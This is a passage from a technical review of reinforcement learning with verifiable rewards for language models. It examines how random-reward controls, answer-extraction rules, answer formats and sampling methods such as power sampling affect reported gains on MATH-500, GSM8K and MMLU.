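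Familiarity with the type of problem remains a possible cause. OLMo-2's mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data, included school arithmetic in a similar style. Applying a familiar procedure to new numbers is still a skill, but the model had it before reinforcement learning.

The conflict with RandomCalculation is also smaller than it looks. Mao and colleagues did eight random-reward runs from each of twelve mid-training checkpoints (saved versions of the same model). The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints, so for most of them, one or two runs would probably have shown no benefit from random rewards.

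### Identical outputs and rewards for two checkpoints

A stronger model usually also generates better training material, so it is hard to tell whether a gain comes from the material or the model. Mao and colleagues separated the two by comparing OLMo-2 at the end of ordinary pretraining with the same model 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They had each checkpoint write four answers to each of 500 problems and assigned rewards by coin flip. They then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, keeping the rewards the same, and repeated this 16 times.

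The main extractor accepted a number almost anywhere in the output. When a model answered the question and then invented another one, the extractor could pick up a number from the invented question. A second scoring rule ignored everything after the start of a new question.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Main score, before → mean after | Best final score | Second rule, before → mean after |
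|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% → 3.1% | 9.5% | 41.5% → 28.8% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% → 18.0% | 80.0% | 14.5% → 38.4% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% → 5.4% | 14.0% | 41.5% → 21.2% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% → 27.2% | 57.0% | 14.5% → 39.3% |

Within each set of answers, both checkpoints had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by luck, so that number can't explain why they responded differently. Something about the checkpoint being trained must matter too.

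The evidence that the mid-training checkpoint improves more is weaker. When that checkpoint trained on the pretraining checkpoint's answers, three of 16 runs gained more than 10 points and six ended at 5% or below. Only one of six planned statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, when trained on those answers.

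The second scoring rule reverses the order of the starting scores. Under it, the pretraining checkpoint started well ahead but got worse. The mid-training checkpoint improved, but on average it still finished below the pretraining checkpoint's starting score. Random rewards may therefore have changed how the checkpoints ended their outputs as well as how well they solved problems.

### Training on random text

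Mao and colleagues next replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens. They trained the final mid-training checkpoint, which had scored 20.5%, on these strings with random rewards. In one condition, the prompt surrounded the random tokens with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the prompt contained only random tokens. All tests used real problems.

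With the instruction, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%, although the training contained no problems to solve. Four runs gained more than 10 points, but eight fell to 5% or below, and the average ended at 17.5%, slightly lower than before training. Without the instruction, every score recorded during training was between 14.5% and 23%.

The instruction clearly made the model's performance less stable. Half of the runs with the instruction gained or lost more than 10 points, while none of the runs without it did. Four runs with the instruction had large gains and none without it did, but this difference is too small to show that the instruction made improvement more likely. The two conditions also used somewhat different random tokens, which may explain part of the contrast.

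Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern with eight runs per condition. It started at about 44%, and its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction and from 43% to 51% without it. Since the random text contained no mathematical problem, training must have produced the high scores by changing something the model could already do when given such an instruction.

### How the response changes during pretraining

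The same study compared true and random rewards at 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints. Mao and colleagues describe three stages, and the table shows one checkpoint from each.

| Stage | Training so far | Score before RLVR | Mean gain, true rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
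| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 |

A model's score before RLVR poorly predicted how much training could improve it. Two pretraining checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but their best runs with true rewards reached 8.5% and 55.0%.

Random rewards had inconsistent effects in the autodidactic stage. Across the mid-training checkpoints, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Fifteen of the 96 runs on these checkpoints ended at 50% or above, compared with none of the 200 runs on pretraining checkpoints. Many more mid-training runs reached 50% but fell back below it as the random updates continued.

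When Mao and colleagues counted only answers on the marked line, all 15 runs fell below 50%, and 11 scored zero. The models had reached these high scores by giving correct numbers outside that line, which is the reverse of the usual format gain.

### What a control run can establish

A successful control shows that a gain of that size was possible without the answer key, on that model and test, but the run with true rewards may have improved in a different way. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, true rewards also made code more common at first, but its share then declined as the model got better at solving problems in prose. True rewards still improved the model when answers containing Python earned nothing. Two runs can therefore reach similar MATH-500 scores after learning different things, so one cannot simply subtract the 21.4 points gained with random rewards from the 29.1 gained with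 true rewards.

A control that fails to improve the model shows that information about correctness mattered, but not that the model learned to solve problems that had been out of reach. If a model gives many different wrong answers and an occasional right one, training needs a signal that picks out the right one, and strengthening that answer is still sharpening. OLMo-2's receptive checkpoint gained 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones. This pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5% under the second scoring rule, not 2.5%, so as much as half of the gain with true rewards may have come from ending the output in the right place rather than from new ability.

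The comparison also depends on the true-reward and random-reward runs being alike in everything but the reward. Mao and colleagues' runs also differed in the strength of an extra training term. They ran four seeds with true rewards and eight with random ones at each checkpoint, so comparing the best scores favours random rewards, which had more attempts. Comparing average scores over the same number of seeds avoids that problem, and reporting every run shows whether an average reflects a general improvement or a few lucky runs.

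## Scoring the same outputs with two answer extractors

Lyu measured format gain without a second training run, using only the outputs of a base model and the model trained from it. Lyu applied two answer extractors to the same stored outputs, so any difference between the extractors' scores comes from how they extract answers.

The outputs came mainly from general multiple-choice tests. When a model trained on mathematics improves on such tests, researchers often conclude that the training carried over to other subjects. That conclusion would be wrong if the model had only learned to put its answers in boxes.

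### Splitting a reported gain

Lyu collected outputs from seven pairs of public models. In each pair, RLVR had produced the second model from the first, with no SFT or distillation in between. The main tests were MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects; MMLU-Pro, its harder successor; and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each model answered 500 questions from each test under two prompts. One prompt asked for a single letter inside \boxed{}, and the other did not specify a format.

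Lyu then extracted the answers with four extractors copied from public code and a fixed extractor written to treat both models alike. The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in a box, after "the answer is", after "Answer:", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, it marks the question wrong rather than dropping it, because dropping hard questions could raise a model's accuracy.

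If h is the public extractor and f the fixed one, the split is:

reported gain = accuracy(trained, h) − accuracy(base, h)

fixed-extractor gain = accuracy(trained, f) − accuracy(base, f)

format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain

format share = format gain / reported gain

On ARC-Challenge, RLVR improved Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30.6 points when the extractor read only boxed answers. With the fixed extractor, the base model scored 78.4% and the trained model scored 88.2%, a gain of 9.8 points. The format gain is therefore 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

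### The result on four 7B pairs

Four pairs showed a clear gain on the multiple-choice tests that the fixed extractor could also read. Three started from Qwen models and one from Mistral-7B. Their average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

These averages cover 46 comparisons, each of one pair on one test, with one prompt and one public extractor. Lyu divided the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so that a comparison with a tiny gain could not dominate the result. A comparison counted only if the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could extract answers from at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for the two models.

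The first condition makes the gains look larger than they usually were. In the 100 comparisons where the fixed extractor could read both models' outputs well enough, the average reported gain was 7.5 points, of which 1.6 remained under that extractor. The format share hardly changes, at 79%, and is 75% under Lyu's least favourable way of choosing comparisons.

The gap between the extractors arose because the base models usually stated their answers in ordinary text, while the models trained with RLVR put many more in boxes. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, 29.5% of outputs from the base models contained a box, compared with 66.9% from the trained models. An extractor that reads only boxes therefore missed most of the base models' answers. Asking for a box in the prompt narrowed the difference but did not remove it. The format share was 79% with that prompt and 86% without it.

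On mathematics, the subject of the training, both models already used boxes, which appeared in at least 96% of the readable outputs on MATH-500 and on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. The average gain for the three Qwen pairs was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor. These were not format gains, although some could still be sharpening. Because the tests outside mathematics were multiple choice and these two were not, Lyu could not tell whether the format gain on those tests came from the unfamiliar subjects or from the type of question.

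To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses, with a third to settle disagreements. They received the question, the options and one response, but not the answer key or the name of the model that wrote it. When the fixed extractor had found a letter, they reported the same letter 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer where the extractor found none. These answers were more often correct for the trained models, so using the language models' readings lowered the format share to 77%.

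The sample was too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ. Nobody has read the responses, whereas Chang and colleagues had people read them for a similar split on their own training runs.

### How much depends on the extractor

The ARC-Challenge outputs in the example give very different gains depending on which program reads them.

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
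| MATH evaluation code | the last box | +30.6 points |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | the last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | a box or a plainly stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | a box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line of the form "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The true gain is probably closer to 1.0 point than to 9.8. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs, but in only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of the 56, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the correct answer. Most of these outputs wrote out the whole option on its own line, and many had a box command without its backslash. Counting the 43 answers raises the base model's score by 8.6 points, to 87.0%. On a sample of 80 questions, the language-model readers scored both models at 90%. Format gain may therefore account for almost all of the 30.6-point gain, rather than only 20.8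 points.

The loss of 1.8 points occurred because Lyu's prompts did not ask for the "Answer:" line, which OpenAI's simple-evals requests in its own prompt. In 14 of 25 comparisons on these tests, the simple-evals extractor scored the trained model at exactly zero.

The largest and smallest gains reported from the same outputs differed by a median of 15 points across all pairs, tests and prompts in the study.

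The 82% therefore mainly reflects extractors that look for boxes. The MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero programs, which find boxes by the same method, account for 89% of the total reported gain. Their format shares are 85% and 83%, versus 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. Without the two box-only programs, the overall format share falls to 63%. Lyu also chose to apply box-first extractors to these multiple-choice tests, although the programs' own repositories do not.

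### Where the format share was small

In a pilot, Lyu tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of its trained versions on MMLU with a prompt that differed from the two main ones. The gain was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor, so the format share was 31%. For the same pair and test, the format share was 88% and 86% under the two main prompts.

Those 12.4 points came mostly from RLVR teaching the model to state an answer more often. The fixed extractor found an answer in 54.8% of the base model's outputs and 75.8% of the trained model's, while accuracy among the extracted answers was almost the same, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Multiplying each extraction rate by the accuracy gives scores of 30.6% and 43.0%, which differ by the full 12.4 points. The format share doesn't count stating an answer more often as format gain, so a low format share doesn't show whether a model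 reasons better or only finishes more often.

On a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with the DAPO recipe, Lyu found a format share of only 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating the outputs, Lyu had said that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7B and below.

The 32B base model boxed its answer as requested in 99.2% of its outputs, compared with 42.2% for the base models in the four smaller pairs. A box-only extractor could therefore already find nearly all of its answers, so training could raise its score very little by teaching it to use the box. Scale may explain the higher rate, but the 32B pair also differs from the others in its training recipe and its laboratory.

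The 2.1% share is less reliable than it looks. When the prompt didn't ask for a boxed answer, the box-only MATH extractor could read at most 3% of the 32B base model's outputs and 19% of the trained model's. The gains of about 10 to 12 points measured with it came from those few outputs. The fixed extractor read most of both models' outputs and gave similar gains, but from a different set of answers. The share also rises to 44% if Qwen2.5-Math's extractor runs without its last step, which searches the text for a letter.

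The main result also covers a narrow set of models. All four pairs come from the SimpleRL releases, and the three Qwen pairs contribute 98.5% of the reported gain. The Mistral pair supplied only two comparisons. Twelve other trained models failed Lyu's entry rule, most because their RLVR runs started from an already distilled or fine-tuned model.

The study also does not show how much of any developer's published gain was format gain. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose 18.6 points on MMLU after training, from 38.0% to 56.6%. On Lyu's outputs for the same model before and after training, with the prompt that asks for a box, the score rose 31.8 points with the box-only extractor and 3.8 with the fixed extractor, and fell 12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. None of these is close to 18.6. SimpleRL-Zoo used a different prompt, a higher temperature and a longer token limit, so measuring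 the format gain in its result would require outputs generated with its settings.

Published results could still contain format gains that come from the answer extractor. Lyu surveyed 18 recent model releases, which reported 17 sets of results on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject. At least 13 of the 17 came from extracting answers from generated text. One came from comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the options, which needs no extractor and so cannot produce such a gain.

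### How extractors that accept any format go wrong

An extractor that recognises more ways of stating an answer can still miss some, and Lyu's counts any output without a recognised answer as wrong. In a pilot on Llama-3.1-8B, this produced a large false loss. Over 100 questions, the extractor found 80 answers from the base model, 59 of them right, and 53 from the trained model, 40 of them right. The score fell by 19 points, although accuracy among the extracted answers rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.5%. Training had moved answers to places the extractor did not search. The box-only MATH extractor could not read either model's answers, so it showed no change.

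Looser rules miss fewer answers but can pick up text that is not an answer. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a response that rejected option A and then chose D. OpenCompass, a widely used testing framework, extracted A. Open-Reasoner-Zero's program has a different fault on multiple-choice outputs. If it finds no box, it returns the whole response, and Lyu's scoring takes the first character, so a response that opens with "Answer" counts as option A.

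Mistakes like these can make a looser extractor less accurate than a strict one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports scores for one stored set of Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 GSM8K questions. A strict rule that read only the number after four hash signs gave 87.9%, and taking the last number in the text gave 90.4%. A loose rule that searched for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%.

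Answer extraction can fail even when the answer is boxed. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* lists errors from an earlier version of the company's public ranking of models. In one, the response put its answer, a number of cars, in a box, but the program extracted nothing.

How often extraction fails depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that pattern-matching rules failed on 97.6% of ARC-Challenge outputs from the smallest EuroLLM model (1.7B parameters) and on none from the 9B version. *ABCD* (2026) found that the main rules could read about 98% of MMLU-Pro outputs for most of the models it tested. An extractor may therefore work well on the models its developers tried but fail on one of the two models in a before-and-after-training comparison.

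Yu and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training language models, called xFinder, to extract the answers. They collected responses from more than ten models and labelled the answers, partly with GPT-4 and partly by hand. They tested xFinder on kinds of task that it had not been trained on. For questions with lettered options, the smallest xFinder model extracted the right answer from 94.8% of responses, compared with 77.5% for OpenCompass and 65.8% for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

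OpenCompass nevertheless correctly judged 87.4% of those responses as right or wrong. A program can misread a wrong answer as another wrong answer and still correctly mark it wrong. A misread right answer is usually marked wrong, so the same error rate lowers a better model's score more and can shrink the measured gain. Suppose an extractor misreads 10% of all outputs and every misread answer counts as wrong. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% then appears as a rise from 45% to 72%, which is three points smaller.

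*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared extractors with human readers. Eight models of up to 8 billion parameters answered MMLU questions under several prompts, and four people identified the intended answer in 1,000 of the responses. The table shows each extractor's agreement with the human readings as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect. The last row shows agreement among the human readers.

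| Reader | Prompt sets an answer format | No format request | Prompt asks for reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching rules | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| xFinder, 8B version | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Another person | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

Both kinds of extractor did worst when models wrote out their reasoning, which is what RLVR trains them to do. The choice of extractor also changed whether reasoning seemed to help. With the pattern-matching rules, the models averaged 57.7% under the prompt that set a format and 57.6% when they reasoned first. With xFinder, the averages were 58.0% and 60.3%, a gain of about two points that did not appear under the rules.

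Some responses have no clear answer. A model may argue for C and then finish with "Answer: A", or give the letter of one option and the text of another. The human readers marked such responses as having no valid answer, while an extractor that picks either letter may give the model credit. Molfese and colleagues conclude that extractors built on language models make systematic errors. When used as an extractor, a language model could also solve the question itself and report its own answer, so Lyu's instructions prohibited this.

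Newer models still lose points this way. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics-olympiad problems, the automatic scorer compared answers with the key by position, so one missing line could cause every later answer to be marked wrong. Lightly cleaning up the stored outputs raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Outputs that already had the right format kept their scores.

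### Three reporting practices

Lyu proposes three practices, none of which requires another training run.

The first is to name the extractor behind every reported score. The name is not always enough. On the ARC-Challenge outputs, Qwen2.5-Math's full extractor gives a gain of 1.0 point, but copying its main function without the final letter search gives a gain of 12.8.

The second is to report how often the extractor returns an answer from the base model's outputs, which researchers can measure before training. On Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice outputs, the MATH extractor returned an option letter 29% of the time, and Qwen2.5-Math's extractor did so 88% of the time. In Lyu's main result, the format share tended to be lower where this rate was higher, but that pattern covers only seven combinations of model and extractor and depends mostly on Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. A low rate suggests that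 the base score may be too low, but researchers cannot use it to predict the size of the format gain.

The third is to score the same outputs again with an extractor that reads both models' stated answers. Researchers should publish that extractor's rates for both models too. Without those rates, a second score on the Llama pair would have looked like a 19-point loss of ability.

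## Training on one answer format and asking for another

Scoring stored outputs twice, as Lyu did with released models, shows how much a gain depends on where the extractor looks for the answer, but not how a model trained on one format responds to a request for another. To test that, Chang and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in their answer format, then asked every model for both formats.

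One format was the box, and the other was a number after four hash signs, which is how the worked solutions in GSM8K end. Both are ordinary choices. The introductory example in the *Quickstart* guide for verl, a reinforcement learning library, trains a model on GSM8K with a reward that requires the hash signs.

### What a test in the trained format misses

Chang and colleagues trained five pairs of models with different random seeds, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Each run used GRPO on 7,377 GSM8K problems for 100 updates. In one run of each pair, the prompt asked for the answer after the hash signs, and the reward counted only answers written there. In the other run, the prompt and the reward both used the box, and the remaining settings were the same. Each model then answered the 1,319 test problems twice, once with each format requested. The table shows strict scores for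 the first pair.

| Model | Asked for hash signs | Asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Hash-trained | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| Box-trained | 56.4% | 92.3% |

Researchers usually test a model only in the format they trained it on. Here, they would see scores of 91.6% for one model and 92.3% for the other, both higher than before training, but miss the 21-point drop in the box-trained model's score when the prompt asks for hash signs.

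The box-trained models still found most of the answers but didn't write them where the prompt asked, so worse arithmetic does not explain the drop. The hash-trained model led the box-trained one by 35.2 points with the hash request and tied with it on the box request. Chang and colleagues then rescored the same responses with Math-Verify, a program that searches the whole response for an answer. The difference between the hash-trained model's leads under the two requests fell from 35.2 points to −1.0. In the other four pairs, the rescored difference was between −0.9 and +1.1.

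Before training, 95.5% of responses to the hash request had a number after the hash signs, counting those that the strict extractor missed because of a currency sign. After training on the boxed format, the share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the five pairs, to as little as 21.1%, and rose by 2.5 points in the fifth. In the four pairs where it fell, almost every response without a hash answer had a boxed one. Two rewordings of the request, tried on 300 of the problems, led to losses in the same four pairs.

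A researcher who trained only one model on the box format could therefore have found a severe loss or none, depending on the seed. Models trained on hash signs showed no such loss and still used the box in at least 99.5% of responses when asked for it.

### How a model comes to prefer one format

To test whether training alone can create a format preference, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two sets of worked solutions. The sets were identical up to the final marker, which was the hash signs in one and the box in the other. The training prompts contained only the question, with no instruction about format.

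On 500 test problems, the model fine-tuned on hash signs scored 53.8% when asked for hash signs and 0% when asked for a box. Under lenient scoring, 56.2% of its responses to the box request contained a correct answer. The model fine-tuned on boxes scored 55.6% when asked for a box and 0.1% when asked for hash signs. Two more seeds gave nearly the same results. Changing the marker in the training solutions was enough to reverse the original model's tendency to use the box.

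Both models' lenient accuracy also fell from 70% to about 55%, so a model can learn a format thoroughly while its answers get worse. Because this control used SFT, it shows that a model can learn such a preference from the marker alone, but not that RLVR produces one in the same way.

Learning one format doesn't always displace another. Chang and colleagues trained OLMo-2 to answer in JSON or XML. Before training, it followed requests for each format more than 97% of the time, and training on either one did not reduce its use of the other in any of three seeds. Familiarity with both formats can't fully explain this, since Qwen2.5-7B also followed requests for each of its two formats at least 95% of the time before training.

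Training a model on one answer format can lower its score on another, and fine-tuning may lower it more than reinforcement learning does. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with multiple-choice, short-text or ranked-list answers. The original model got 43.2% of the short-text questions right. After fine-tuning on lists, it kept writing lists whatever format the prompt specified, and its short-text score fell to 1.2%. Three models trained on lists with reinforcement learning scored between 19% and 30%, still well below the original model.

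*Omni-Thinker* (2025) compared two models trained with GRPO, one to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter and the other to write out the full answer. When prompted for free-form answers to MMLU-Pro questions, the full-answer model scored 51% and the letter model 41%. The paper attributes the difference to deeper reasoning encouraged by writing full answers. But a lingering habit of answering with a letter could produce the same difference, as formatting habits did with boxes and hash signs.

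The problem extends beyond answer markers. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow instructions while solving mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning for reasoning often made models less compliant, especially when their responses were long. Simple interventions recovered some compliance but reduced reasoning performance.

One possible remedy is to vary the format during training. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 13 prompt templates and rewarded it for following each template's format. Its accuracy was similar across templates. When they removed the format rewards but kept the varied prompts, the model largely ignored the format instructions. But their accuracy reward always read the final answer from a box, so the experiment did not test whether a model trained this way would still follow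 a request to mark its answer with hash signs.

### Splitting a strict gain in two

The gains that Chang and colleagues measured also need explaining. Let S be a model's strict score and L its lenient score on the same responses. The strict–lenient gap is L − S, so S = L − gap. Subtracting the score before training from the score after it gives

strict gain = (L after − gap after) − (L before − gap before)

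which rearranges to

strict gain = reduction of the gap + lenient gain

On GSM8K, the strict score of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 11.1% before training to 75.4% after, while its lenient score rose from 70.7% to 75.4%. Of the 64.3-point strict gain, 59.7 points are the closing of the initial gap between the two scores, and 4.6 points are the gain in the lenient score.

The table gives the same split for three more models, all trained and tested with the hash format. The lenient score comes from Math-Verify for the 7B Qwen model, and for the others from an extractor that reads the hash answer if there is one and otherwise looks elsewhere in the response. One row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

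| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Strict gain | Gap reduction | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% → 75.4% | 70.7% → 75.4% | 64.3 points | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% → 41.5% | 37.8% → 42.9% | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% → 85.4% | 81.3% → 85.4% | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% → 91.6% | 91.6% → 91.6% | 13.9 | 13.9 | 0.0 |

Most of each gain came from closing the gap, but the three models other than Qwen2.5-7B also gained 4 to 5 points under lenient scoring. OLMo-2's lenient gain was similar in two more seeds. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.2 and 0.7 points under Math-Verify in two more seeds, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

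### The same training with a different request

Much of the gap disappears without any training. When Chang and colleagues reworded the request for hash signs, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose from 11.1% to 54.4%, while its lenient score stayed at 70.7%. Adding one worked example to the prompt instead raised the strict score to 55.5%.

The trained model scored 74.5% with the reworded request, so the strict gain from the same training run was 20.1 points instead of 64.3. About 16 of the 20.1 points were gap reduction and 4 were lenient gain. The rewording greatly reduced this model's strict gain but barely changed its lenient gain.

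SmolLM2's lenient gain was less stable. The reworded request alone raised the untrained model's lenient score from 37.8% to 41.2%, which is most of the 5.2-point gain that training had produced with the original wording. With the new wording, training added only 1.0 point.

The choice of format affects the measured gain as much as the wording does. In one comparison, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the hash format raised its strict score by 69.1 points, while training it on the box format raised the score by 6.9. The two trained models finished with similar scores, so the gains differed mainly because the untrained model scored 7.1% with hash signs and 68.8% with the box. Two more pairs of runs showed almost the same difference. SmolLM2, which rarely used either format correctly before training, gained about 30 points with each.

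Chang and colleagues also changed the reward while still testing with the hash format. When the reward required a correct answer but no longer required the hash signs, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average strict gain over three seeds fell from 62.7 points to 7.3. This drop indicates that most of the original gain depended on rewarding the hash signs, although the average is a poor guide to any one run, since individual runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9.

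The medical models showed a similar pattern. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions raised the score in that format from 13.4% to 39.3%, but raised the short-text score by only 3.1 points and the list score by 0.1. Asking the untrained model to reason before choosing had already raised its multiple-choice score to 31.2%.

### Having people read the answers

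A lenient extractor can also misread a response, so Chang and colleagues had people judge a sample of 625 responses. The judges looked for the committed answer, meaning the one the model settled on. If a response explicitly withdrew an answer and corrected it, the correction counted. If it gave two conflicting answers and withdrew neither, the judges could not simply choose the one that matched the answer key.

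Two people who had not worked on the study read each question and response without the answer key and recorded whether the response gave a definite answer. They saw the key only after those records were locked, and then judged whether that answer was correct. A third person settled disagreements without knowing which model had written the response.

The sample covered three comparisons. In the third, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH-500, asking for answers marked with hash signs both times, and averaged the results over three seeds. The middle column gives ranges because the readers could not tell whether some responses were correct.

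| Comparison | Strict gain | Estimated gain in committed answers | 95% interval for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 points | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to +30.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to +24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to +6.3 |

The intervals are wide because the readers judged only a small share of the responses. For the trained 1.5B model, they judged 61 of 1,319. Chang and colleagues also used a conservative method that widens the intervals so that all of them should contain the true values at once.

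All three intervals include zero, but that is not evidence that the gain was zero. For the 1.5B model, the sample can't establish whether committed answers improved, because it is compatible with no change, with the 4.6-point gain found under lenient scoring, and with a large gain or loss.

The sample still shows that the strict gain overstated the improvement in committed answers. The program scored every response, so the strict gain of 64.3 points has no sampling error from choosing which responses to read. Even if committed answers improved by 30.4 points, the top of the interval, the strict gain would be 33.9 points larger, so more than half of it had no matching improvement in committed answers. The same subtraction gives a gap of at least 7.1 points for SmolLM2 and 2.3 points for the MATH-500 comparison.

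Lenient scoring of all 1,319 responses provides the best evidence for a small real gain in the 1.5B model, with an interval of 2.2 to 7.1 points. The interval assumes that the extractor is equally accurate on both models' answers, and the human sample is too small to confirm that assumption.

### Why the split is not a split into format and reasoning

Like the extraction-rate identity, this one describes scores without explaining what caused them. The MATH-500 results show that it can be very wrong to read gap reduction as format learning and lenient gain as better reasoning.

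In one of the three runs, the strict score with the hash request rose by 15.8 points while the Math-Verify score fell by 8.2, so the gap between them shrank by 24.0 points. When the prompt asked for a box, the same model's Math-Verify score was 0.6 points higher than before training. The fall with the hash request is therefore weak evidence that the model became worse at mathematics.

Responses from another run suggest that the model had learned from GSM8K, where answers are whole numbers, to write only digits after the hash signs. In 67 of the 500 responses, it put the correct answer in a box and then a wrong one after the hash signs. In one, it boxed −50 and then wrote 50. In another, it boxed the complex number 6 + 9i and then wrote 69.

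On the 320 MATH-500 problems whose answers were non-negative whole numbers, the number of correct hash answers rose from 178 to 246, although Math-Verify found almost the same number of correct answers before and after training (246 and 245). On the other 180 problems, the number of correct hash answers fell from 87 to 13. The overall strict score barely moved because the format gain on the first group offset the loss on the second.

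A lenient score can therefore fall because a model has learned a format too rigidly, or rise through sharpening alone. Finding the cause requires changing part of the setup and measuring again, as Chang and colleagues did with the prompt, the marker and the reward.

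## Matching the gain without changing the weights

Chang and colleagues recovered much of one model's strict gain just by rewording the prompt. Other researchers keep the prompt and change how the base model generates text, either by changing the rule for drawing tokens or by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The weights stay as they were before RLVR, so if the base model matches the trained one after such a change, it should already have had the ability.

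Matching the gain without changing the weights doesn't show that the base model already had the ability if the intervention supplied it. A sampling method may generate many drafts where the trained model generates one, so extra computation could explain part of the match. Other interventions use the trained model or data from it, which may pass on what it learned. A failed match is only weak evidence that the base model lacked the ability, because a better intervention might have succeeded.

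### Drawing whole answers in proportion to p^α

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) changed the sampling so that the base model's most probable complete answers came up more often. It used no trained model or answer key. Ordinary sampling produces a complete answer in proportion to its probability p, while the paper's method, power sampling, is meant to produce it in proportion to p^α, with α greater than 1. At the paper's usual setting of α = 4, an answer twice as probable as another would come up 16 times as often.

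A low temperature also favours probable text, but it adjusts each token's probability without accounting for the text that could follow. Suppose a model has four possible answers. One starts with token A and has probability 0.4, and the other three start with token B and have probability 0.2 each. The table compares the methods at α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

| Method | Weight of A | Weight of B | Chance of opening with A |
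|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.4 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 40% |
| Low temperature | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | 31% |
| Power sampling | 0.4² = 0.16 | 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 | 57% |

Suppose opening A leads to the single most probable answer, while opening B leads to several less probable answers whose total probability is higher. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of the answers behind each opening and then squares the total, which favours B. Power sampling squares each answer's probability before adding, which favours A because the most probable answer lies behind it. Karan and Du expect power sampling to help with reasoning, where a likely-looking step can leave the model with only improbable ways to continue.

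Calculating the exact chances would mean summing over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate them with a Markov chain, a series of random revisions in which each version depends only on the one before:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
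3. The program keeps the new version with probability R, or always if R is above 1. Otherwise it restores the old one.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The ratio in step 3 is

R = [p(new)^α × q(old)] / [p(old)^α × q(new)]

where q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version. Dividing by q(new) corrects for versions that come up often only because the model drafts at a low temperature. With enough rounds, the chain would produce answers in proportion to p^α.

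### Power sampling against GRPO

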